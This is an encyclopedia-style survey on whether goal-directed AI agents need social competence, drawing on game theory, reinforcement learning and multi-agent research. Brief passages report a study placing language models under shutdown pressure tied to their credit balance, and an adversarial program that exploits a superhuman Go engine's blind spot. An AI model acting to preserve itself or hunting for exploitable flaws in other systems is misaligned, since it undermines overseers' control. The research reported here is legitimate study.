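# Do goal-directed agents need social competence to succeed among other agents?

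## What success and social competence mean for an agent among others

In artificial intelligence and game theory, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Delivery robots, trading programs, human drivers and language models that book travel are all agents. When several agents share a road or a market, the best way for one to reach its goal may depend on what the others do. Researchers have disagreed since at least the 1990s about whether an agent in such settings needs social abilities as well, or whether pursuing its goal competently is enough.

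A goal-rational agent chooses the action it expects to serve its stated goal best and considers nothing else. In *Beyond Goal-Rationality*, Barnes, Ekárt and Lewis (2020) take the term from the sociologist Max Weber's typology of social action and judge that most agents in machine learning fit it. They use "interference" for any effect, good or bad, that one agent's actions have on another's ability to reach its goal, even if nobody intends or notices it. Their example is the 2010 stock market crash, which wiped out a trillion dollars in 36 minutes, at least partly because automated trading agents interacted in ways their designers had not foreseen. Those designers had only partial knowledge of others, as is normal. An agent may be unsure of other agents' goals, strategies or abilities, or whether any others exist.

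### Games, payoffs and equilibria

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a game as two or more players, with a set of strategies and a payoff function for each. A strategy specifies what the player does at every point where it has to choose. A payoff is a number representing how highly the player values an outcome, and it can reflect anything the player cares about, including money, winning or a feeling of guilt. A theorist can therefore always write concern for others into the payoffs and describe a generous act as goal-rational. So the question of whether goal-rationality is enough is meaningful only if the goal is fixed beforehand, as the designer stated it.

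A best response is the strategy that gives an agent the best outcome, given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and a game can have several equilibria.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sorts games by how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, whatever raises one player's payoff raises the others' too. The standard example of the opposite extreme, pure conflict, is the two-player zero-sum game, where one side wins exactly what the other loses. Games between these extremes are called mixed-motive games. Pure conflict is rare. If games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the outcomes, there are 144 games for two players with two strategies each, and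 the vast majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to side together.

AI research won much of its early fame in chess, Go and two-player poker, which are all zero-sum. These games are unusually favorable to an agent that knows nothing about its opponent. An equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum result against any opponent. The equilibria are also interchangeable, so a player can use its strategy from any equilibrium without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. Other games generally lack both properties.

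### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots meet in a corridor and can pass safely only if both keep to their own right or both keep to their own left. If both keep right, each gets a payoff of 1. If both keep left, each gets 1.2, because the path is shorter. If they choose differently, they block each other and each get 0.

Let *p* be the chance that the other robot keeps right. Keeping right then earns *p* on average, and keeping left earns 1.2 × (1 − *p*), so right is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55. A robot that knows nothing about the other and sets *p* at 0.5 will go left, expecting 0.6 instead of 0.5. If nine in ten robots in this building actually keep right, it will earn an average of 0.12 per meeting, where keeping right would have earned 0.9.

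The robot picked the best action given what it believed, but the path that is best in an empty corridor was the wrong one here. Both-right and both-left are each a Nash equilibrium, and a newcomer can't tell from the payoffs which one is in use in the building. The one in use is a convention, a pattern of behaviour that each agent follows because it expects the others to, even though other patterns would also work. There is also an equilibrium in which each robot picks right at random with probability 0.55. The robots then block each other about half the time and each get an average payoff of 0.55, less than under either convention.

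The robots' interests do not conflict here. Both benefit from being on the left together, and a little information about each other (a glance, a signal, an arrow on the floor) helps them more than any amount of goodwill.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Better information does not help the players in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below come from the Axelrod documentation's *Background to Axelrod's Tournament*, which describes the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. The row player's payoff is listed first.

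| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player whose opponent cooperates gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is the best response either way, so two goal-rational players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) points out that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Nor does it require selfishness, since the members of a group who rationally pursue any goals, including charitable ones, may all achieve less than if they had not done so.

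When agents interact repeatedly, each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives an example with different payoffs. One player chooses Up or Down, and the other chooses Left or Right. Down always gives the first player a higher payoff (2 instead of 1 against Left, 4 instead of 3 against Right). But the second player's best response to Down is Left, so a first player who keeps choosing Down ends up with 2 a round. If the first player keeps choosing Up instead, it in effect teaches an attentive partner to play Right, and gets 3 a round. A far-sighted goal-rational agent could work this out, but only if it knew that its partner adapts rather than treating it as a fixed part of the environment.

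### Three meanings of success

Shoham and colleagues wrote their article partly out of exasperation that researchers on learning among several agents were pursuing different aims under one name, which made their results hard to compare. Some asked whether a set of learning programs settles into an equilibrium, others how much reward a program collects, and others what a team achieves together. Stone (2007) replied in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that the subject is too broad for game theory to frame usefully, but the complaint about inconsistent measures of success still holds. At least three things can count as success for an agent among others.

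The obvious measure of success is the agent's own payoff, but even this needs a time span and a comparison. One popular standard in machine learning is "no regret", which means that over the long run, no single fixed action would have earned noticeably more against the moves the opponent actually made. In an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, meeting this standard requires permanent defection, because defecting would have earned more against every one of those moves. The standard doesn't account for how the opponent would have responded if the agent had played differently. Two players who meet it each earn 1 per round, while two who return cooperation for cooperation each earn 3.

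Stable behaviour is also desirable. Barnes and colleagues measure volatility, meaning how widely values vary over time, separately from whether agents reach their goals, because an agent may learn to reach its goal and then lose the ability when others nearby change what they do. But stability alone isn't enough, since an agent can be stable in behaviour that doesn't suit its setting, such as a robot that always keeps left in a building where others keep right.

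Finally, success can be measured for the group. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the individual perspective, which aims at one agent's goals, from the planner perspective, which aims at the welfare of a whole population. Success from these two perspectives can differ even when nobody's interests conflict. If all the robots in a building keep right, they earn 2 per meeting when they could earn 2.4, and no robot can fix this alone.

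In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the three measures of success give different results. An agent maximizes its own payoff by defecting, and any inclination to cooperate only lowers that payoff. Mutual defection is also stable, since neither player has a reason to switch. But the pair's total payoff is 2 when both defect, 5 when only one cooperates and 6 when both do, so even a lone cooperator who gets nothing improves the group's outcome. A claim that agents do or do not need social competence is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure it uses.

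### Skill and disposition

"Social competence" is ambiguous too. It can mean skill at predicting, communicating with and influencing others, following conventions, and making and keeping commitments, all in service of the agent's goal. It can also mean something closer to good character, a standing tendency towards conformity, fairness or keeping promises that can lead an agent away from its best immediate action. This tendency is more clearly called a social disposition. An agent can have either without the other. A confidence trickster has social skill but no disposition to be fair, and a robot may always give way to others without understanding why they would want it to.

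Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, treats social intelligence as a capacity to achieve one's goals, "rather than a disposition to be good", and says it serves for deceiving and exploiting others as well as for working with them. She adds that an agent needs no social competence to follow a convention built into it as a fixed constraint, because the designer has already done the thinking.

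Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, turned the same idea into something measurable. Competitive social intelligence is the capability to obtain the best performance where other agents compete for the same rewards. Cooperative social intelligence is the same capability where other agents share the rewards. Being generous or outgoing earns no credit unless it improves performance. Leaving aside a weight for the position an agent occupies, their general measure for an agent π is

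Υ(π) = Σ_μ w(μ) Σ_l w(l) R(π, μ, l)

where μ runs over environments, *l* over line-ups of other agents, the *w*'s are weights that say how much each counts, and R is the average reward π can expect in that environment with that line-up.

An agent's score depends heavily on how the tester weights the line-ups. An always-left robot scores 1.2 among left-keepers and 0 among right-keepers, so whether it outscores an always-right robot depends on how many of each the tester includes. On this definition, social intelligence is always relative to a particular set of other agents. Clever agents make a task easier as teammates and harder as opponents. Success depends on the other agents even in pure conflict. Shoham and colleagues note that the equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random, never wins the world championship. The 2005 winner attributed his victory to reading his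 competitors' minds. The example is partly humorous, but a player who predicts an opponent's habits can take advantage of them, and random play cannot.

Telling skill from disposition in a working system is harder than defining them. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, distinguish how far agents want to cooperate from whether they have the means, such as communication, reputation or a way to commit themselves. An agent that gives up reward for another may care about it, or may simply expect a favour back. Changing the circumstances can reveal the motive. An agent that helps a copy of itself out of real concern should continue when the copy's reward conflicts with its own, while one that helped only because their goals coincided should stop. Perrault and Wilder tried such tests on leading language models in a simulated workplace, where each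 model earned credits, paid 10 a round for upkeep and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. The models differed substantively in their reasons for what they did. The researchers also warn that rewording the task can change the behaviour dramatically, so it is doubtful that these models had a settled disposition.

### A short history

The psychologist Edward Thorndike coined "social intelligence" in 1920 to describe people. Conte extended the idea to software in 1999, when programs were beginning to shop and negotiate for their users. One of her examples is BargainFinder, an early price-comparison agent that several CD stores banned, presumably because it made their prices easy to compare. Researchers then studied parts of the problem separately. In *Curing Robot Autism* (2013), Kaminka objected that roboticists kept adding social rules one task at a time, and called for general building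 blocks that would work in any task. In *Don't Lose Sight of the Forest* (2016), Norling complained that the field studied norms, trust and reputation in isolation although each affects the others. In 2020, the cooperative AI programme of Dafoe and colleagues grouped much of this work under four headings: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Dafoe and colleagues define social intelligence as the ability of groups to cooperate effectively, whereas Conte had insisted on locating it in the individual. Later tests put more weight on dealing with strangers. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues score language-model agents in unfamiliar situations with unfamiliar partners, sometimes as the majority and sometimes as lone visitors. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding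 agents working together did much worse than one agent given the same total workload.

### Five positions

Five answers to the question recur in this literature. The first is that pursuing the goal well is enough, because a capable goal-rational agent will acquire whatever social skills its goal requires. Conte and her colleague Cristiano Castelfranchi, who developed a theory of social action for artificial agents, hold that an agent must model other agents and reason about what they believe and want. Others would have the agent follow conventions and norms (shared standards whose breach others disapprove of or punish), even when it cannot work out the reasons for them. Writers most concerned with the prisoner's dilemma want the agent to commit itself in advance, or to give others' interests some weight for their own sake. Still others would leave the agent unchanged and rely on rules and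 institutions, such as traffic laws, contracts and reputation systems, to make goal-rational behaviour turn out well.

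## The view that pursuing the goal well is enough

On this view, if predicting, persuading and cooperating with others help an agent reach its goal, an agent that pursues the goal sufficiently well will learn to do these things, just as it will learn to open doors if the goal lies behind one. If they don't help, the agent is better off without them. Either way, the designer doesn't need to add social skills separately. "Enough" here means enough for the agent's own payoff, which is also the measure of success in most of this section.

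In a panel discussion published as *Rationality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Binmore, Castelfranchi and colleagues, 1998), the economist Ken Binmore gave a reason for leaving out social dispositions in particular. He argued that people respond to incentives, so a workable society cannot rely on them being saints, and that only equilibria are viable in the long run. Castelfranchi, also on the panel, warned that designers who borrow the economists' framework may accidentally import selfishness with it, even though rationality is compatible with any motive.

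### Reward is enough

The best-known statement of this view is *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), by four DeepMind researchers. They work on reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it over time. They hypothesise that all the abilities we associate with intelligence can be understood as serving to maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff about the location so that other squirrels don't steal them. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would benefit from encouraging young children to make less mess. Even a reward of 1 for each round pebble collected could lead a capable agent to persuade people to help, or to found a pebble-collecting company.

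Other agents need no special treatment in this scheme, because everything outside the agent's decision-making counts as its environment, including its body. Formally, another agent that reacts to how it has been treated is like a jammed door that opens only on the nth attempt. If the agent can't tell which strategy the others will follow, it has to hedge. If they are learning to exploit it, it may have to hide information or act at random.

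Silver and colleagues also see advantages in maximising reward rather than looking for an equilibrium. A reward maximiser can take advantage of other agents' mistakes, whereas an agent playing an equilibrium strategy assumes that they play well. A game may also have several equilibria with different payoffs, but for an agent in a given environment there is only one maximum total reward. In the corridor from the previous section, a robot that has spent a day in the building will have noticed that most others keep right, and will keep right too.

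"Reward is enough" acknowledges limits to its claim. A newborn gazelle has to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions, so this knowledge must be innate, and in an artificial agent it must be built in by design. Social skill can therefore be left to learning only where the agent has time to learn, and a robot on its first trip down the corridor has had none. The paper also offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent will need, and it accepts that one can construct environments in which learning fails. It conjectures that powerful learners in rich environments will, in practice, become intelligent.

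### Can the claim be false?

The claim that pursuing reward explains intelligence is easily confused with the "reward hypothesis", proposed earlier by Richard Sutton, one of the four, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) distinguishes the two. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by a Markov reward, roughly one that depends on the current situation and not on the history. That is a problem for a designer who wants an agent to keep its promises, since whether an action breaks a promise depends on what the agent said earlier, although recording the promise as part of the current situation would solve this. It is much less of a problem for Silver and colleagues, who need only some simple reward, such as the one for pebbles, to make social skill worth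 having.

Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) that the hypothesis is circular. Maximising reward is supposed to produce intelligence, but intelligence is defined as the ability to achieve goals, and reward measures whether the agent achieves them. Roitblat compares this to the explanation given by Molière's doctor, that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing property.

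The charge seems right about part of the argument. Silver and colleagues write that if an environment needs social intelligence, "reward maximisation will produce social intelligence". If "reward maximisation" means behaving in the best possible way, this claim is true by definition and doesn't help a designer. But their conjecture about learners could turn out false. It would count as evidence against the conjecture if a powerful learner with plenty of experience, in a world where social skill helps, kept doing badly until someone gave it a component built for dealing with others. Experiments with unfamiliar partners and with language models come close to this test.

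Roitblat also objects that reward can only select among behaviours that are already available. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. The main example in *Reward is enough* is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go when its only reward signal was whether it won or lost. But its designers also gave it the rules, a method for searching through possible moves, and an opponent. It learned by self-play, training against copies of itself. Whoever picks an agent's training partners decides a good deal about which social skills will be rewarded.

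Other critics doubt that maximising a single numerical reward is enough for social intelligence. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, lists social intelligence among the things that reward maximisation fails to explain, and traces the idea to behaviourism and to the economists' picture of a purely self-interested human. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that reward maximisation can produce learning and imitation, but think social intelligence means balancing several objectives. An agent facing competitors must weigh its main goal against how its actions will affect their future choices, and a partnership lasts only if everyone in it finds the trade-off acceptable.

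The example about competitors isn't persuasive, because a far-sighted agent already considers an opponent's future choices if they affect its own future reward. It doesn't need a second objective for that. The mathematical argument is better. Suppose an agent can choose between outcomes worth 10 to itself and 0 to its partner, 0 to itself and 10 to its partner, or 4 to each. If its reward is a weighted sum of the two values, with weights adding up to 1, one of the lopsided outcomes always scores at least 5 and the even one always scores 4, so no choice of weights will make the agent pick the even split. A designer could instead reward the smaller of the two values, which is also a single number, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis. But somebody has to choose the formula, and an agent won't correct a bad choice by pursuing the goal well.

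### A guarantee against any opponent

The safety that zero-sum games offer an ignorant agent is easy to see in matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the other player's payoffs are the reverse. If the matcher shows heads with probability *p* and the other player does so with probability *q*, the matcher's average payoff is

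(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1)

At *p* = 0.5 this is 0, whatever *q* is. The opponent's skill therefore makes no difference, even if the opponent knows that the matcher is choosing at random. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a strategy like this, called a minimax strategy, which secures the best result a player can guarantee against any opponent.

This safety means giving up gains against a predictable opponent. By the same formula, if the opponent shows heads 70% of the time, a matcher who knows this and always shows heads earns 0.4 a round on average, while the random player earns zero.

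| Matcher shows heads | Against 70% heads | Against always tails |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 75% of the time | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Always | 0.4 | −1 |

Any attempt to profit from the opponent's habit exposes the matcher to loss if the habit changes.

Go is zero-sum too, but even its best programs can be exploited. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues trained an attacking program against KataGo, which plays far better than any human, and won more than 97% of the games. The attacker was not good at Go in the ordinary sense, but it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not recognize that the ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tried three defences: training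 on positions set up by hand, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

This is consistent with von Neumann's theorem, which is about a perfect minimax strategy. If scoring rules out draws, one colour always wins at Go under perfect play, so a perfect player who alternated colours with an opponent would lose at most half the games. KataGo only approximated such a strategy, and did so poorly in positions that its self-play had rarely or never reached. A program is called "superhuman" for its results against people and earlier programs, which is a much weaker standard than being safe against every opponent. The attacker practised against KataGo specifically and found a mistake it could exploit, as Silver and colleagues would expect of a reward maximiser.

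### Learning to predict one another

Outside zero-sum games, the best result an agent can guarantee itself is often poor. The robot in the corridor can guarantee an average of 0.55 by choosing its side at random, but it would get at least 1 by following the others' convention. To do better, it has to learn what they do. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer identified conditions under which this kind of learning succeeds for players who play the same game together repeatedly.

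The players in Kalai and Lehrer's model are Bayesian. Each begins with a set of strategies that the others might be following and assigns each strategy a probability. These probabilities are its prior. During the game, the player shifts probability towards the strategies that fit the actual moves well, and it always plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer required each prior to give some weight, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, a condition they called a grain of truth. If every player's prior meets this condition, their predictions of each other become accurate and they end up playing close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

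The grain of truth, which is the prior weight *w* that the player gives to the true strategy, can be very small. The player's overall forecast gives any sequence of moves at least *w* times its true probability, so the forecast can't stay bad forever. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite the standard result that total prediction loss over an infinite game is at most proportional to log(1/*w*). For a weight of one in a million, log(1/*w*) is about 20 bits.

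Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate the theorem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. One strategy in the set never defects first. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the set, so both players have their grain of truth. Depending on their priors, they either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever. When they both defect, their predictions are perfect, but they earn only 1 per round. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) warns that the same can happen with far more powerful learners. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, so learners can converge to an equilibrium without cooperating.

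Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit-for-tat to the set of strategies the players consider removes the grain of truth, because the best response is then no longer in the set. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who has defected but thinks the other may be playing tit-for-tat may want to go back to cooperating, and none of the original strategies ever does that.

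Meulemans and colleagues explain why adding the missing best response can create the need to add another. Once player 2 considers a new strategy for player 1, player 2's beliefs change, and so does player 2's best response. Player 1 may never have considered this new response, and adding it changes player 1's beliefs and best response, and so on. The players therefore need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

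Two results from around the turn of the century suggested that no large set of this kind exists. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise both. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that in many repeated games, including matching pennies, no set of strategies can meet four conditions together:

- Each player learns to predict the other.
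- The set allows simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions.
- For every strategy that randomises, the set has a deterministic one that only ever picks actions to which the first gives at least some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best response within the set.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. The matcher's best response is to copy the other player's coin, and the other player's is to show the opposite of the matcher's. They can't both succeed, so if both choose deterministically, at least one of them has predicted wrongly or is not playing a best response.

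Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a further difficulty in 2001. A rational player is willing to randomise only if two actions are worth exactly the same to it. Adding small random amounts to the payoffs makes the probability of an exact tie zero. The players then stop randomising, which in matching pennies brings back the conflict just described. They almost certainly fail to learn to predict each other, and their play doesn't settle into an equilibrium.

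Leike and colleagues got around these results by using a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with a probability greater than *p*?", even when the program itself consults the oracle. A program could contradict the oracle by asking which of two outputs it is more likely to give, and then giving the other one. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering such questions at random. If it gives each answer half the time, the program gives each output half the time, so neither is more likely. Using the oracle, Leike and colleagues constructed a set that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set.

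The set avoids Nachbar's theorem by breaking the third condition, since it contains randomising strategies that no deterministic member can shadow. Wyeth and colleagues answer Foster and Young by noting that the set is countable, so disturbances by arbitrary real numbers can't occur in it, and that the oracle can adjust the values of two actions until they tie exactly. This reply is mathematically reasonable, but it does little to help an agent whose payoffs are noisy. Wyeth and colleagues also report that the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one.

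Their results include perhaps the best formal support for the first position. The players have no built-in concept of another agent, and they need not know which game they are in, how many other players there are, or whether there are any. Each uses Thompson sampling, which means picking one hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, acting on it for a while and then picking again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is close to a best response tends to 1, so in the long run they respond to others about as well as anyone could.

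This result holds only in the long run, though. Approximations to the oracle converge on the right answers, but nobody can tell at any given moment how close they are. The result also doesn't extend to every Bayesian agent. Leike and colleagues describe two agents that play matching pennies without knowing the game, with a payoff of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails for ever, and the other player always shows heads. They average 2/3 and 1/3, and either could do better by changing its play. Neither tries, because each has a prior that makes it almost certain that any deviation would lead to zero reward for ever. Each agent's prior contains a grain of truth, but the agent never collects the evidence that would correct the rest of its beliefs.

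Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this, but exploring can do lasting damage when other agents hold grudges. These learners meet a standard that compares an agent with the best it could still do from its present position. Suppose an agent defects once, to explore, against a partner who never forgives. From then on, the best it can do is keep defecting, and it counts as optimal while earning 1 a round.

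### No-regret learning and its gap

Some learning methods do without beliefs about the other player. "No regret", described in the previous section, is the most popular standard for them. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, give the usual definition, under the name external regret. If the agent plays *a*₁, *a*₂, … and its partner plays *b*₁, *b*₂, …, the agent's regret is

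max over *a* of Σ_t [G(*a*, *b*_t) − G(*a*_t, *b*_t)]

where G is the agent's payoff and *a* is a single action played in every round. Algorithms exist that keep the average regret per round close to zero against any partner, however hostile. The gap noted earlier is visible in the formula: the *b*'s stay the same in both terms, however the partner would have reacted to *a*.

Suppose two agents each play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs used earlier. The agent that always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99, for a total of 104. Constant cooperation would have earned 3 against the same moves (one cooperation and 99 defections), so this agent has no regret. The agent that always cooperates earns 300, but defecting against the same 100 cooperative moves would have earned 500, so its regret is 200.

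In 2012, Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed a fix they called policy regret. It compares the agent's total reward with what the agent would have earned by playing one fixed action from the start, with the partner reacting to that action.

| Play against tit-for-tat | Total payoff | Usual regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

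An agent can learn to keep its policy regret low if its partner's memory is short, but it has to hold each action for several rounds before judging it. Against tit-for-tat, a single defection brings 5 and a single cooperation straight afterwards brings 0, so defection looks better. But ten defections in a row after a spell of cooperation bring 14, while ten cooperations in a row after a spell of defection bring 27. The agent learns that cooperation brings more without a theory of its partner or any liking for it, as the first position predicts. However, Arora, Dekel and Tewari also proved that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every partner with an unlimited memory. A partner who never forgives is again the simplest example, because by the time the agent learns that it shouldn't defect, it has already defected.

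Loftin and colleagues keep the usual measure and ask whether agents that meet it can also cooperate with one another. Their agent starts by playing its part in an equilibrium agreed in advance. If its regret grows too large, it switches permanently to a standard no-regret algorithm. Two copies will very probably keep to the agreement, and the switch protects each one against any other agent. However, the agreement has to be an equilibrium of the single-round game. Agents in the corridor could agree to both keep left, but in the prisoner's dilemma they could only agree to both defect.

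Agents also need some way to reach the agreement. Loftin and colleagues observe that a population of such agents could open every game with a secret sequence of moves, and drop the agreement with anyone who failed to produce it. A newcomer could not work out the sequence before the first move, however well it pursued its goal. It would then face partners who were only protecting their own payoffs, and would have to coax them into cooperating.

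### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues think the usual training methods are wrong for social settings. Standard reinforcement learning reinforces what worked in the past, which is sensible while the environment stays the same. But other learners change while the agent is learning about them, so the agent should act on a forecast of what they will do next. In late 2025, Meulemans and colleagues still considered robust learning in mixed-motive games unsolved. Their criticism applies more to Silver and colleagues' conjecture about learners than to the Silver framework, which allows an environment to change and react.

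Meulemans and colleagues propose agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Other agents are predicting what each agent will do, so it can't predict them well without some idea of what they expect from it. If the agents resemble one another, perhaps because they are copies of the same model, what one is about to do is also evidence about what the others will do.

This can change which choice is better in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even for an agent that cares only about its own payoff. Let *s* be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. The average payoff is then 3*s* if the agent cooperates and *s* + 5(1 − *s*), or 5 − 4*s*, if it defects. Cooperating has the higher average payoff when *s* is greater than 5/7, or about 0.71. For two identical copies, *s* is 1, so cooperating yields 3 and defecting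 yields 1.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound, and so about what a goal-rational agent should expect from each action. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so it favours cooperating with a copy. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes, and it favours defecting because the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues side with the evidential view. They prove that a learner which prefers simple explanations will always treat its own behaviour and its environment's as linked to some degree, because a world of similar agents has a shorter description than a world of dissimilar ones.

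Cooperation benefits an agent only if the link is real. An agent that sets *s* to 0.9 gets 0 against an unconditional defector. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents, given a grain of truth, come to play nearly best responses to their beliefs about how similar they are. Those beliefs match the agents' true similarity only if further conditions hold.

They also prove that agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail. For any number of steps, there is an environment and a measure of simplicity for which the agent never settles on the best response to its own beliefs, even though the truth is among the hypotheses it considers. The result also covers agents that leave themselves out of their model of the world. It doesn't refute Silver and colleagues, who allowed that learning can fail in specially built environments. But every real agent can plan only a limited number of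 steps ahead, and in these environments more experience doesn't make up for that limit.

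## The view that an agent must model the other agents

The learners in the previous section have no built-in idea that other agents exist. They can learn to predict others well, but only after long experience, and one early mistake can lose them a partner for good. Supporters of the second position would have the agent start with the assumption that some things in its world have beliefs and goals of their own. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who walks fast while looking at a phone. A driver needs to know whether this person has noticed the car, which the pedestrian's speed and direction don't reveal.

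An agent that models others can still be goal-rational, since it uses the models to pursue its own goal. The designer adds this skill without adding a social disposition. Success in this section again means the agent's own payoff, which in common-interest games is also its partner's.

### Beliefs and goals about other minds

In *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents*, Castelfranchi (1997) starts with agents that share a world and therefore interfere with and depend on one another. He distinguishes weak social action, which is based on beliefs about other agents' minds, from strong social action, which is based on goals about their minds and actions. In the corridor, a robot that steers around another robot as it would around a parked trolley is not acting socially. If it keeps right because it believes the other intends to keep right, its action is weakly social. If it flashes an arrow to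 make the other believe it is keeping right, its action is strongly social, because it has a goal about what the other believes.

The two most important kinds of strong social action in this theory are goal delegation and goal adoption. An agent delegates a goal when its plan relies on another agent to achieve that goal. It adopts a goal when it takes on the goal because another agent has it. A simple exchange needs both, since each party delegates one goal and adopts another. Castelfranchi treats delegation and adoption as the basic components of commitments and contracts, which in turn are the basis for exchange, cooperation and organisations.

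Castelfranchi's main claim is that all social life, including competition, rests on what individual agents think and do about one another, and that important forms of coordination require agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. But he also holds that thinking, communicating and agreeing are not enough, so he does not expect agents to succeed just by modelling other minds well. Patterns of dependence arise without anyone planning or noticing them, and they shape what agents can achieve together.

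### Whom an agent needs and who needs it

Castelfranchi, Cesta and Miceli (1993), in *Foundations for interaction*, argued that any theory of interaction presupposes a theory of interdependence, because dependence explains why an agent would have goals about others in the first place. Miceli and Cesta (1993), in *Strategic Social Planning*, state the central definition formally. Agent *x* depends on agent *y* for an action *a* that serves a goal *p* when

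GOAL(*x*, *p*) ∧ ¬CANDO(*x*, *a*) ∧ CANDO(*y*, *a*) ∧ (DONE-BY(*y*, *a*) → EVENTUALLY *p*)

In words, *x* wants *p*, *x* can't do *a*, *y* can, and if *y* does *a* then *p* will come about.

Their example is an office where the e-mail server is down. John wants to send a message and can't reset the server, but Carol can. John has to find out whether she will. He might see her walking to the server room, or know that she needs e-mail herself, in which case he only has to wait. Resetting the server might be part of her job, or she might owe him a favour. Failing that, John can look for something Carol needs from him. He knows ancient Greek, and she needs a translation.

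That last option takes more reasoning about Carol's mind than the others. John must make sure she knows he can translate Greek, since otherwise he has nothing to offer. He must also convince her, by a promise or a threat, that she can get the translation by resetting the server. This doesn't assume goodwill on either side, but their needs must be roughly equal in importance. John may even decide not to ask, for instance if he is trying to show how capable he is.

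In 1994, Jaime Sichman and colleagues turned these ideas into a procedure. Each agent keeps a description of every other agent's goals, actions, resources and plans, and uses it to build a network of who depends on whom. When two agents need each other, one can propose that they work together if they need each other for the same goal, or propose an exchange if the goals differ.

d'Inverno and Luck, in *Sociological Agents for Effective Social Action*, found some of the terms in dependence networks ambiguous, such as what it means to own a resource. They also thought the networks concentrated on problems at the expense of solutions. Their agents sort their plans by how much they involve others. A self-sufficient plan uses only the agent itself, neutral objects and helpers that it owns. When every plan for a goal needs somebody else, the agent can look for the "least-fuss" plan, which disturbs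 the fewest agents that are already using something it requires. A good model of other agents can thus show an agent how to leave them alone.

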